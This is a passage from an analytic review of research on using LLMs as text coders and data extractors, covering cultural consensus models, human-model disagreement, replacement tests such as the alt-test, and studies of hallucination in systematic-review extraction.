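With two possible answers, this becomes 2*a* − 1 = *D*ᵢ*D*ⱼ, the same equation as before, with competence equal to 2*p* − 1. A human coder who is right 90% of the time has a competence of 0.8, meaning she knows 80% of the answers and guesses half of the remaining 20% correctly. Once researchers have everyone's competence, they can infer the answer key by giving more weight to more competent people's answers.

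The theory includes a test of whether there is a single answer key. If there is, one competence score per person should explain how often each pair agrees. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which looks for the smallest set of underlying scores that can reproduce the table of agreements. Everyone should score positively on the first factor, which should be several times as large as the second. A common rule sets the minimum ratio at three to one, and *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* uses this rule to look for shared knowledge about food.

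The method does well when there is a single answer key. Romney and colleagues gave 41 students 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. The first factor was about five times as large as the second, and the competence estimates correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores, corrected for guessing. The inferred key was right on 39 questions and wrong only on the false claim that the star of *Spartacus* was named Burton, which most of the students believed.

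Romney and colleagues then analyzed data on 27 diseases from informants in urban Guatemala. For questions about which diseases were contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second explained 8%, which is a clear sign that the informants shared one answer key. For questions about which diseases needed hot or cold remedies, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative scores on the first factor. Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants had no coherent set of shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

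Passing the test is weaker evidence of a single correct reading than it seems. In the no-error example, the two humans and the LLM fit a single key perfectly, with competences of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, although nearly 40% of the passages support two readings. Adding more humans of the same kind wouldn't help, because the test uses only agreement between pairs, and two humans would still agree 82% of the time and a human and the LLM 74%. To detect the second reading, a researcher would have to look at how three or more humans split on the same passage.

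Coders who are not independent can also pass the three-to-one rule easily. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) had a single LLM answer moral dilemmas as four different personas from each of 20 countries. Every country's panel passed, with a median ratio of about 23 for one model and 22 for another. The paper reasonably takes this as a sign that the personas are not unrelated caricatures, but their agreement on an answer is weaker evidence for it than agreement among four independent people would be.

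### More than one answer key

A failed test can mean that people share no beliefs, or that different groups have different ones. Mueller and Veinott's method lets each group have its own answer key. It sorts people into a chosen number of groups, finds the answers that best describe each group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The researcher tries several numbers of groups and keeps the number that gives the best fit after a penalty for complexity.

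Mueller and Veinott use 19 US Senate votes on labor issues to illustrate the problem. The first factor was 25 times as large as the second, which would pass the three-to-one rule, but more than half the senators had negative scores. Their method found four groups, which split almost perfectly by party.

They then reanalyzed the Guatemalan data on hot and cold remedies and found two groups. The groups agreed about 13 diseases and disagreed about the other 14. For those 14, one group tended to prescribe hot remedies for contagious diseases and cold remedies for the rest, while the other did the opposite. The apparent lack of shared beliefs was at least partly a conflict between two sets of beliefs. CCTpack, a software package for this kind of analysis, now includes a hot-cold dataset as its example of two cultures.

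This seems close to what a researcher would want for defensible readings. If six coders hear irony in the interviews and six take the patients at their word, the analysis might recover a key for each group. But it works best when the keys are very different. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, show that the correlation between two people's answers is the product of three others:

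(person 1 with key 1) × (person 2 with key 2) × (key 1 with key 2)

Suppose the ironic and literal keys give the same label for 90% of passages, with "yes" and "no" equally common. The correlation between the keys is then 0.8. If the two groups of coders are the same size and all coders are equally careful, the first factor will be (1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 9 times as large as the second, apart from sampling noise. Every coder will also have a positive score, so the data will pass the test for a single key. By the same formula, the ratio falls below three only if the keys disagree on more than a quarter of passages.

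For a more careful check, Anders and colleagues fit the model with a given number of keys, simulate new data from it, and see whether the factors in the simulated data match those in the real data. They warn that the factors may still not reveal a second key if it is very similar to the first or if few people follow it. In their simulations, the method could recover groups with as few as six members who answered 30 questions. Most coding projects have two or three human coders, and a single LLM with its own reading would be a group of one.

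The method also assumes that each person follows one key throughout. But in the no-error example, each human hears irony in one passage and takes the next literally, so sorting the coders into groups would miss the second reading.

Even when the analysis finds a second key, it shows only that some coders share a pattern of answers. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) notes that consensus models assume the consensus answer is correct. That assumption is reasonable when an anthropologist wants to know what a community believes, but a whole group of coders can misapply a codebook. Suppose half the coders trained with someone who wrongly told them to count complaints about waiting times as distrust. They would form a distinct second group, just as coders with a defensible ironic reading would.

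LLMs can also share an answer key that differs from the human one. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) compared ten mostly older LLMs with people in ten countries who had answered the World Values Survey. On questions about science and technology, the LLMs had a stronger consensus than the people did, but it matched the human consensus on fewer than half of the questions. Pothugunta and Lalor also warn that a high competence score means closeness to the majority pattern, not better cultural knowledge. A researcher who, after a year on a hospital ward, hears resignation where other coders hear deference would get a low score even if she were right.

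## Do models and people disagree about the same texts?

Models and people largely disagree about the same texts. When people disagree about how to code a text, models disagree more with people and with each other. The best evidence comes from Nakamura and colleagues, who compared 13 LLMs with three human coders on texts from 14 political science papers. They conclude that ambiguous texts and codebooks cause much of the disagreement. Their conclusion is harder to establish, because difficult texts with one right label would produce the same pattern.

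### Fourteen coding tasks

Nakamura and colleagues took one yes/no concept from each paper, such as negative campaigning in election messages, and drew 100 texts at random. All three were PhD students trained in political science, and each coded every text. They worked alone and did not discuss hard cases, so that they, like the models, had only the codebook to go on. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, released in May 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026.

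Alpha among the three humans was 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02, slightly worse than chance, for emotive rhetoric in parliament. An alpha of 0.4 divides the tasks into two groups of seven.

| | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average alpha among the humans | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between models and humans, without Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Apart from Mistral 7B, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Some of the low alphas reflect the prevalence paradox. In four tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were "yes", and alpha was below 0.45 even though the humans agreed on more than 85% of the texts.

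Agreement between humans is a fairer benchmark than perfect agreement, since no model can match three people who disagree. But a model can meet this benchmark and still make a different kind of mistake than humans do. Suppose two humans each mislabel a random 10% of passages in the patient interviews. They will agree on 82% of passages. Now suppose 10% of passages are ironic, and a model misreads all of those but labels the rest correctly. It will also agree with each human on 82%, but its mistakes will all affect patients who speak ironically.

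The benchmark also depends on which people do the coding. Nakamura and colleagues had 165 American crowd workers each code 20 texts using the same codebooks, and these workers agreed with the three PhD students much less than the recent models did.

### The texts that divide people

To see which texts produced the disagreements, Nakamura and colleagues set aside one human at a time and checked whether the other two agreed on each text. They then compared each model with the human they had set aside. On the more reliable tasks, the models' average agreement with that person was 0.89 when the other two agreed and 0.66 when they disagreed. On the less reliable tasks, the averages were 0.81 and 0.65.

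With only two labels, when two people disagree, the third must agree with one of them, so the third person's label is always the majority label. The 0.66 therefore means the models gave the majority label on about two thirds of the texts that split the humans two to one, compared with the half expected from guessing.

The models also disagreed with each other more on texts where the human coders disagreed. Gini impurity measures the models' disagreement as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that answer "yes". It is 0 when all 13 models agree, 0.14 when one dissents and 0.26 when two do. On the more reliable tasks, it averaged 0.075 for texts where the humans were unanimous and 0.250 for texts where they split. Most models were also more likely to change their answer on the split texts when the prompt changed slightly.

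Experts also disagreed more about the texts that divided the models. Five political scientists who work on climate security or World Bank lending coded 20 texts each from the matching task. Half were the texts on which the models agreed most, and half were those on which they agreed least. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second, not far above the 50% expected from coin tosses. These percentages are rough because there were only 40 texts in all.

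*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found something similar when it asked models and three human annotators questions about court opinions and allowed the answer "Unknown/Hard to Say". The less the humans agreed on a question, the more often the models gave that answer. For most models, giving it was also the most common way of disagreeing with a human. A yes/no format would have made many of these uncertain answers look like direct contradictions of the human's answer.

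Disagreement between models can therefore help researchers decide which texts to review. Nakamura and colleagues recommend reading those texts first, revising the codebook, and repeating until clearer rules no longer help. They also propose bounds on a study's results that allow for the remaining ambiguity. They advise leaving out models that agree with humans much less than humans agree with each other, since these models may disagree simply because they can't follow the codebook.

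*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) found that labels varied much more between models from different companies than between models from the same one. Prompting models to imitate individual experts, using details such as their dissertations, produced little variation. When GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro coded 825 utterances that experts had already labeled, their accuracy fell as they disagreed more. Part of that fall is unavoidable, because when three models give three different labels, at most one can match the expert's.

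### Ambiguous or just difficult?

One text that coders disagreed on is a speech to the United Nations on behalf of the Maldives, which describes climate change as a threat to the survival of the country's people. Under the codebook, the label is "yes" if a speech treats climate change as a matter of security, conflict or instability, and "no" if it discusses climate change without that framing. The codebook lists existential harm as a borderline case but gives no label for it. Both labels look defensible here, and the disagreement is at least partly due to the codebook.

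But the overall pattern could arise without any texts like this. Suppose every text has one right label, and three quarters of the texts are easy while the rest are difficult. Suppose also that every coder, human or model, independently mislabels 2% of the easy texts and 30% of the difficult ones. A model will then agree with the human set aside on 90% of texts when the other two humans agree and on 66% when they disagree, close to the 0.89 and 0.66 for the more reliable tasks. Any two humans will agree on 87% of texts, which was also the average on those tasks.

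Now suppose the difficult texts instead support both labels, and each coder picks the more obvious one 70% of the time. All the agreement figures stay the same, but the model's error rate drops from 9% to 1.5%. Finding that the same texts are difficult for people and models therefore doesn't show whether those texts have two defensible readings.

Changing the codebook provides better evidence. One of the 14 tasks was to decide whether Cold War advisers to American presidents were discussing an adversary's domestic politics. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, more explicit rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with the humans. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse, perhaps because they had more trouble following the longer instructions.

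The humans had already coded the same 100 texts and written the new rules themselves, so they may have remembered their earlier difficulties or fitted the rules to these texts. But memory can't explain the models' improvement. Crowd workers, randomly assigned to one version of the codebook or the other, also did better with the clearer one. The old rules probably caused much of the disagreement on this task. Some of the old labels may still have been errors, because clearer wording can also keep people from misreading a rule that had only one reasonable meaning.

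The study has other weaknesses. The three coders were the researchers themselves, and they had no training on the tasks. A trained team would probably have agreed more and set a higher benchmark. GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, helped write the codebooks, which could have made the instructions easier for models to follow.

Nakamura and colleagues addressed some of these concerns by repeating the comparison on three other studies, using more detailed codebooks that earlier researchers had written. In the two studies that allowed a comparison of alphas, their alphas were 0.51 and 0.55, against 0.45 and 0.56 for the original coders. GPT-5.5 agreed with the original coders almost as well as those coders agreed with each other, with alphas of 0.44 and 0.54. The models again disagreed more on texts that divided people. Poor coders or machine-written codebooks are therefore unlikely to account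 for the whole result, but people and models could still be making the same mistakes.

### When a model contradicts everyone

A model's disagreement with unanimous human coders is stronger evidence of a model error than its disagreement with one side of a split. This holds in both versions of the example with easy and difficult texts. The table shows what percentage of the model's disagreements with the human majority are model errors.

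| | Difficult texts have one right label | Difficult texts support both labels |
|---|---|---|
| All three humans agree | 89% | 32% |
| The humans split two to one | 50% | 1% |

If every text has one right label, a model that sides with the minority in a two-to-one split among human coders creates a tie between two equally accurate pairs, so it is wrong half the time. When it contradicts three people who agree, it can be right only if all three made the same mistake. If the difficult texts support both labels, nearly all of the model's disagreements with the majority on split texts are defensible, and its errors are mostly on easy texts, where the humans are usually unanimous.

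The averages from Nakamura and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often models disagreed with unanimous and with split human coders. On the more reliable tasks, the three humans were unanimous on about 81 of every 100 texts. The average model contradicted them on about five of those 81 and departed from the majority on about seven of the other 19. The rate was much higher on the split texts, but over 40% of the disagreements were still on texts where the humans were unanimous. Those five texts are the best place to start looking for model errors. The average includes Mistral 7B and other old models, so the best recent models probably contradict unanimous humans less often.

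Human coders can all agree and still be wrong, especially if they have similar backgrounds. On the texts where the models mostly agreed, the models matched the three PhD students 96% of the time but the subject experts only 90%. The students and models may have shared a reading that specialists would reject. With so few texts, one or two labels could also explain the difference.

### Dividing errors between the task and the model

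In *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, Xu and colleagues propose using two new annotators to estimate how much of a model's error comes from the task. They tested this on four tasks from education research, such as rating how grammatical a language learner's sentence is, and had two graduate students code 40 items per task.

Let *h* be the rate at which the students' labels differ from the gold labels, and *m* the model's rate. The model's error then has two parts:

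task-inherent error = *hm* / (*h* + *m*)

model-specific error = *m*² / (*h* + *m*)

Xu and colleagues apply the formula separately to labels one step away from the gold label and to labels further away. GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks, but the task-inherent error differed by less than 1% between them and stayed nearly constant across prompts. They conclude that better models and prompts mainly remove model-specific errors and do little about ambiguity in the task.

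The formula would tend to produce that result whatever caused the errors. Suppose the students' rate is 0.20.

| Model's error rate | Task-inherent part | Model-specific part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

When the model's error rate falls from 0.30 to 0.20, the task-inherent part falls only from 0.12 to 0.10. The formula assigns the other eight percentage points to the model, even if the improvement came entirely on ambiguous items. A fall from 0.30 to 0.25 changes the task-inherent part by less than one percentage point, so the stability that Xu and colleagues report comes partly from their formula.

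They also suggest that the task-inherent error from a simple prompt can predict the best accuracy that better prompting could achieve. In the first row, that would mean the model's error rate can't go below 0.12. But if a better prompt reduced it to 0.10, the formula would lower the task-inherent part to 0.07.

Because the formula uses only the two error rates, it classes half of a model's errors as model-specific whenever the model errs exactly as often as the students. The result is the same whether the model and the students give identical answers on every item or never depart from the gold labels on the same item.

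A more informative measure would be how often the model and the new annotators give the same item the same non-gold label. Frequent overlap would suggest a shared cause, but someone would still have to read the items to identify it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the gold labels being sound.

The distinction between near misses and larger errors is still useful. The two students ranked the tasks by how blurred the boundaries between neighboring categories seemed and by how hard it was to tell distant categories apart, and their rankings matched the kinds of error they had made. When they rated how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said, most of their errors were near misses. An extra 200 labeled examples considerably improved the models' accuracy on that task, perhaps because the examples clarified the boundaries, though this explanation is tentative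 with only four tasks.

### One model's answers and many people's

A researcher with only one model could run it many times and see whether its answers vary most on the texts people disagree about. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had labeled each comment with one or more of 27 emotions or as neutral. Four models (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B) each labeled every comment 40 times. The researchers varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

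The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much the spread of a model's answers differs from the spread of people's answers. It is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they have no label in common. The four models had average divergences between 0.45 and 0.59. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model trained on this dataset, averaged 0.30.

Inoshita and colleagues also checked whether the models' answers varied more on the texts where people's answers varied more. The correlation was only 0.20 to 0.24 for the four models, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa.

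The small number of annotators explains only part of the divergence. Suppose half of all people would call a comment "amusement" and half would call it "annoyance". Three annotators would all give the same label a quarter of the time, and in those cases a model that reproduced the even split perfectly would have a divergence of 0.31. But averaged over all possible panels of three, its divergence would be about 0.09, far below what the four models scored. RoBERTa also did much better against the same annotators.

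The four models often differed from people even on comments where all the annotators chose the same emotion. Their divergence on these comments was 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa had learned how the annotators labeled comments from thousands of examples, while the four models had only a short prompt. Three of the four used "disapproval" much more often than people did and "neutral" less often, which looks like a systematic difference in where models and people set the boundary between the two labels. Agreement was highest for gratitude and love, which people tend to express in obvious words, and lowest for approval and realization.

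Inoshita and colleagues warn that randomness in a model's answers differs from disagreement between people. Forty answers from one model are more like one reader changing their mind than 40 readers with different backgrounds. That may be why they found a weaker link with human disagreement than Nakamura and colleagues, who compared 13 models. The studies also used very different tasks, with 28 labels in one and mostly two in the other, so the comparison is only suggestive.

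### When can a model replace a human coder?

A researcher may be less interested in why a model disagrees than in whether it can take a person's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a procedure for deciding this, which they call the alt-test:

1. Have at least three people label the same items. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough.
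2. Set one person aside. On each item, see whether the model or that person matches more of the remaining people.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person (ρ_f), and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model (ρ_h). Ties count toward both.
4. Test whether ρ_f is greater than ρ_h − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of using a model. The suggested values are 0.1 if the people are crowd workers, 0.15 if they are skilled annotators and 0.2 if they are experts.
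5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

With three people and two labels, a model can lose on an item only by contradicting all three. If it sides with a lone dissenter, it ties with everyone. If it sides with the majority, it beats the dissenter and ties with the other two. For each person, then,

ρ_h − ρ_f = (share of items where the model contradicts all three) − (share where that person is alone and the model sides with the majority)

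On the more reliable political science tasks, the average model contradicts everyone on about 5% of texts and beats each person on about 4%, so this difference would be about one percentage point. The model would probably pass with any of the suggested allowances.

If a model passes, using it instead of another person from the same pool is reasonable given the lower cost, but it may still make many errors. Suppose three experts agree on all 300 texts in a test and a model labels 45 of them differently. The model's deficit is 15%, significantly below the allowance of 20%, so it passes even though most of those 45 labels are probably errors.

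Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for categorical labels, a model that always gives the majority label gets the best possible score on the alt-test, so a model with a defensible minority reading can at best tie. For subjective tasks such as spotting hate speech, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to sensitive annotators or to labels that only one person chose.

Rare categories are a problem here too. In one set of summaries, experts gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. An old Mistral model passed the test for consistency because it also gave high scores almost always. Calderon and colleagues note that a model that gave only the top score would pass too, and they propose giving rarer scores more weight.

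The original alt-test requires the same people to label all the items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) remove that requirement in *AltRA-Test*. Their test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether alpha stays about as high. By default, the test allows disagreement (1 − alpha) to rise by at most a tenth. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 35% of model-dataset combinations with the standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each model. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

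For one set of images, Omar and colleagues had gold labels independent of the annotators being compared. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when each item has one clear answer.

Model failures are most worrying where people agree strongly. On a dataset about loneliness, alpha among the humans was 0.90. Replacing one of the three human labels with Gemini 3.1 Pro's lowered alpha to 0.57, and using GPT-5.6 Terra's instead lowered it to 0.38. Disagreement among the humans can't explain much of these drops. Either the models misapplied the instructions or the humans shared an understanding that the instructions did not convey.

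Passing the test means very little when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed once alpha among the humans fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. The emotive-rhetoric task, with a human alpha of −0.02, falls below that threshold.

A pass can also hide a poor match with some annotators. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when compared with the whole pool of annotators. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately for 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. Omar and colleagues also note that the test cannot detect errors that a model shares with the human annotators.

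## What does checking disputed answers against the source show?

When a model and a person disagree about a document, a checker can reread the document to see which answers it supports. In the most detailed study of this kind, the model was inaccurate in about 6% of the disagreements and the human in about 18%. Both answers were acceptable in many of the others, but the number depends on how the checker treats incomplete answers and reasonable inferences, and checkers often disagree about those.

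### Seventeen questions about 187 papers

Researchers who write a literature review usually fill in a table with the same kinds of facts about every paper, such as its aims, methods and results, a step called data extraction. In *Hallucination vs interpretation*, Long, Boscardin and colleagues (2025) used LLMs to rebuild the table from a published review of AI in medical education. They asked 17 questions about each of the review's 187 papers, which gave 3,179 pairs of human and AI answers to compare.

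Eight questions offered a choice of categories and nine asked for free text. Some needed only a simple answer, such as the paper's title, while others needed judgment. The SAMR question asked whether AI had substituted for an existing teaching task, augmented it, modified it or made a new kind of task possible. Another used Kirkpatrick's levels, which sort studies by whether they measured learners' reactions, learning, behavior or wider results. For every question, the model had to find relevant quotations, explain what they implied and then answer.

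Long and colleagues used kappa to measure agreement on the categories and a similarity score from 0 to 1 for free text. Kappas ranged from 0.25 to 0.99 across questions. Every model did well on titles, aims and results, and poorly on SAMR, Kirkpatrick's levels, study design and a study's reasons for using AI. Long and colleagues dropped GPT-5 from further analysis because it had information about the published review and had probably been trained on the answers.

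People had trouble with the same questions as the AI. Two of the researchers answered five of the questions again for 30 papers, and their agreement with the original table varied across questions almost exactly as the AI's did (a correlation of 0.99). GPT-4o-mini also tended to be less consistent on the questions where it agreed less with people.

The human and GPT-4o answers disagreed in 769 pairs (24.2%). GPT-5-mini compared each answer with the paper, without comparing the two answers to each other. The researchers then sorted the faults into inaccuracies and insufficiencies. An inaccuracy was a serious misclassification, the omission of a major element, or a claim that the paper did not make. An insufficiency was a lack of detail or the choice of a neighboring category.

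| Result of the check | Pairs | Share of disputed pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers complete and justifiable | 330 | 43% | 10.4% |
| An insufficient answer, but no inaccuracy | 253 | 33% | 8.0% |
| Only the human inaccurate | 138 | 18% | 4.3% |
| Only the AI inaccurate | 47 | 6% | 1.5% |
| Both inaccurate | 1 | 0.1% | 0.03% |

The AI was therefore inaccurate in 48 pairs (1.51%) and the humans in 139 (4.37%). Long and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from interpretation rather than hallucination. They are probably right that hallucination explains little of it, but their figure for interpretation is too high.

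### How much of the disagreement was interpretation?

Long and colleagues attribute 583 pairs, or 18.3% of the total, to differences of interpretation, including the 253 pairs with an insufficient answer. Some of these answers may have been defensible choices between neighboring categories. Others listed only some of the countries where a study took place, or one stage of education when the study covered several, and these omissions are errors even if the rest of the answer is right.

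Without the 253 pairs, interpretation accounts for 10.4% of all pairs. If every insufficient answer counts as an error, the AI's error count rises from 48 to as many as 183 (5.8%) and the humans' from 139 to as many as 285 (9.0%). The humans would then have about one and a half times as many errors as the AI, instead of nearly three times as many.

The type of question also matters a great deal. Adding up the published counts for each question gives:

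| Type of question | Disputed pairs | Both answers justifiable |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 420 | 260 (62%) |
| Categories | 349 | 70 (20%) |

The questions about a study's results and its implications accounted for 136 of the 330 justifiable pairs. Two people can summarize the same results accurately and mention different findings, even if they understand the paper the same way. The category questions are much closer to coding interviews with a codebook, and only a fifth of the disputes over them had two justifiable answers.

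The oddest result is for SAMR, which Long and colleagues treat as a prime example of a question open to interpretation. It produced 97 disputes, more than any other question, but the checker found two justifiable answers in only one of them. It classed 79 answers as one level away from the best one and another 29 as inaccurate. These counts fit two explanations. Most papers may have one correct SAMR level that people and models are bad at finding, or the checker may have assumed that there was one correct level and marked defensible readings as near misses.

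### Weaknesses in the check

Long and colleagues did not check the 2,410 pairs on which the AI and the humans agreed, so the AI's 48 inaccuracies are a minimum. If both had made the same mistake in 2% of those pairs, the AI's total would double to 96 and the humans' would rise to 187. The humans would still have made 91 more, because each shared mistake adds one to both totals. So if the check of the disputed pairs was sound, the ranking of humans and AI is more certain than either error rate.

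The check may have favored the AI. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o both come from OpenAI, and models can share errors, so GPT-5-mini may have marked some of GPT-4o's misreadings as correct. Long and colleagues do not report testing how often a human checker would have reached the same verdicts.

The human extractors may also have followed different rules from those in the AI's prompts, since they had filled in their table for the original review before anyone wrote the prompts. The check found 23 inaccurate human answers about which AI method a study used, often because the human had applied "deep learning" too freely. Some of these could be mistakes, and others could come from a broader definition of the term.

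Long and colleagues also gave the model an advantage by revising the prompts until agreement with the human answers stopped improving. Their first prompt about Kirkpatrick's levels was little more than a request for a number. In the final one, they defined each level and told the model to ignore measurements of an AI's own performance. Good codebooks need rules like these, but the researchers fitted them to the same human answers they then used to measure agreement. On a new review with untested prompts, agreement would probably be lower.

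The comparison between humans is the weakest part of the study. Its correlation of 0.99 comes from five questions, and 30 papers are too few to rule out a moderate difference between human-human and AI-human agreement. The people who supplied the second set of human answers had already compared AI and human answers while developing the method, so they were not new to the task. All the researchers are named as inventors on a provisional patent application for the extraction process.

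### Would hallucinations be spread evenly?

Long and colleagues also argue from the pattern of agreement. If hallucination had caused most of the disagreement, they would have expected similar rates across questions and papers. They would also have expected it to lower the AI's agreement with people more than people's agreement with each other. Instead, agreement varied by question in much the same way in every comparison.

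The expectation of similar rates is doubtful. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* found that 25 of about 484 extracted items (5.2%) were completely false, and that false information was more common when the paper did not report the item. A model that fills such gaps will hallucinate most on questions that papers often leave unanswered. People may also disagree on those questions, because they have to decide whether a vague remark counts as an answer. Hallucination could therefore produce much the same pattern of disagreement as differences in interpretation.

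Half of the AI's 48 known inaccuracies concerned SAMR or Kirkpatrick's levels, and none concerned countries, aims, results, implications or medical specialties.

The direct check is better evidence against hallucination. Long and colleagues classed none of the disputed answers as a "factual lapse" by the AI, meaning a claim that the source paper stated something it did not. The unchecked pairs are less of a problem here, because a person and a model are unlikely to invent the same fact. An invented detail could still have gone unnoticed in a free-text answer that otherwise matched the human's.

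But the finding of zero hallucinations depends partly on how the researchers sorted the errors. In one case, the AI treated a survey about AI use as a study that had used AI to generate content. Long and colleagues count this as a misclassification, but the AI also claimed something that the paper does not contain, which is a hallucination under the definition used here.

Other extraction studies have found clear fabrications. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues tested ChatGPT and a research tool called Elicit and counted seven confabulations, about 4% of the extracted data. Long and colleagues had GPT-4o find quotations before answering, which may have helped it avoid fabrications. GPT-4o is now an old model, so neither study gives a good estimate of how often current models fabricate.

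### A test with blinded adjudicators

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, ran a larger and better controlled comparison, covering 9,341 data elements from 63 studies in six ongoing systematic reviews. A version of Claude extracted the data and a person verified it in one process, while people did all the work in the other. Adjudicators who did not know which process had produced an answer then assessed the differences.

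| | AI with human verification | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Incorrect | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The processes agreed on 77.2% of the elements, close to the 75.8% that Long and colleagues found. Missing data was the most common error in both. The AI-assisted process had slightly fewer errors and saved a median of 41 minutes per study, but the difference in major errors was too small to mean much.

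These figures also show that some disagreements involved no error. If every element had one right answer, each disagreement would include at least one error, so the two error rates would add up to at least 22.8%, the rate of disagreement. They add up to 20.0%. Therefore, on at least 2.8% of elements (about 260, or roughly one disagreement in eight), the processes gave different answers and neither counted as wrong. The number is higher if both processes were wrong about some of the same elements.

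The 9.0% error rate is for a model and a person working together, so it gives little indication of how often Claude was wrong before anyone corrected it. The Claude versions in the study also date from 2023 and 2024. People also produced the reference standard, which a preprint of the study, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, calls "enhanced human data extraction". Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether two answers matched and how serious an error was required subjective judgment.

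### Do checkers agree on what a hallucination is?

Checkers can agree almost perfectly when they have narrow rules and verified answers. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators checked responses from 17 models against verified answers and supporting evidence. A made-up claim presented as fact counted as a hallucination, while a wrong answer that expressed uncertainty counted as an ordinary error. Kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model.

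Agreement is lower when the source is hard to read. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, two people judged whether items that models had extracted from medical studies were errors. They agreed on 90% to 96% of background items, depending on the model, but on only 76% to 87% of items about outcomes.

The definition of hallucination can matter more than the difficulty of the source. For *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected 900 answers that small models gave to general questions. A human annotator marked an answer as a hallucination if it contradicted the short reference answer or made a false factual claim. A second annotator labeled 300 of the answers, and the two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.81.

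LLM judges then labeled the same answers under different instructions. One version stressed faithfulness to the reference answer, and another stressed that a claim could be missing from the reference without being false. Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra" and a model replies, "Canberra, which became the capital because Sydney and Melbourne were rivals." A judge looking for support in the reference would flag the extra history, but one looking for falsehoods would not.

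| Judge | Accepted answers flagged, faithfulness instructions | Accepted answers flagged, factual instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 54 |

The disputed answers are those that the judge called hallucinations and the human annotator did not. GPT-5.4 produced five times as many of these disputes under the faithfulness instructions. On the answers from one small model, its kappa with the annotator rose from 0.02 to 0.62 when the instructions changed. Most of the 381 disputed answers counted as judge errors only because the annotator was looking for falsehoods, and many of the judge's labels could be correct for someone who wanted to know whether the reference supported every claim. Changing the instructions affected Claude Opus 4.7 much less, so two strong models can apply the same instructions quite differently.

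### The errors that first readers miss

Checkers also overlook errors, especially in long texts that are mostly right. For *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections and divided the answers into short sections. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers read the sections and marked factual errors. GPT-5 also looked for errors.

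Medical experts and professional fact-checkers then adjudicated 834 sections. In nearly all of them, the first readers had disagreed or only GPT-5 had flagged an error. By either group's standard, an individual first reader had caught only about 20% of the errors.

GPT-5's measured performance depended almost entirely on whose labels counted as correct. The first readers had found errors in only six of the sections on which they all agreed. Against those labels, GPT-5's precision was 2%, because the readers had labeled nearly every section it flagged error-free. After adjudication, its precision was 90%.

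This does not mean that GPT-5 was right 90% of the time in any ordinary sense, because adjudicators read its comments before giving their final verdicts, and a persuasive but wrong comment could have misled them. The adjudicators also sometimes counted citation problems and missing information as errors, although the first readers' instructions did not ask them to check for either. Still, the first readers clearly missed a good deal, since the medical experts reported a major error in 35% of their initial judgments, before they had seen any comments.

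Two adjudicators of the same type judged some sections, and Cecil and Freedman's counts allow agreement to be worked out separately for each verdict.

| | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Sections judged twice | 114 | 203 |
| Raw agreement | 81% | 67% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Agreement on "error" | 0.89 | 0.78 |
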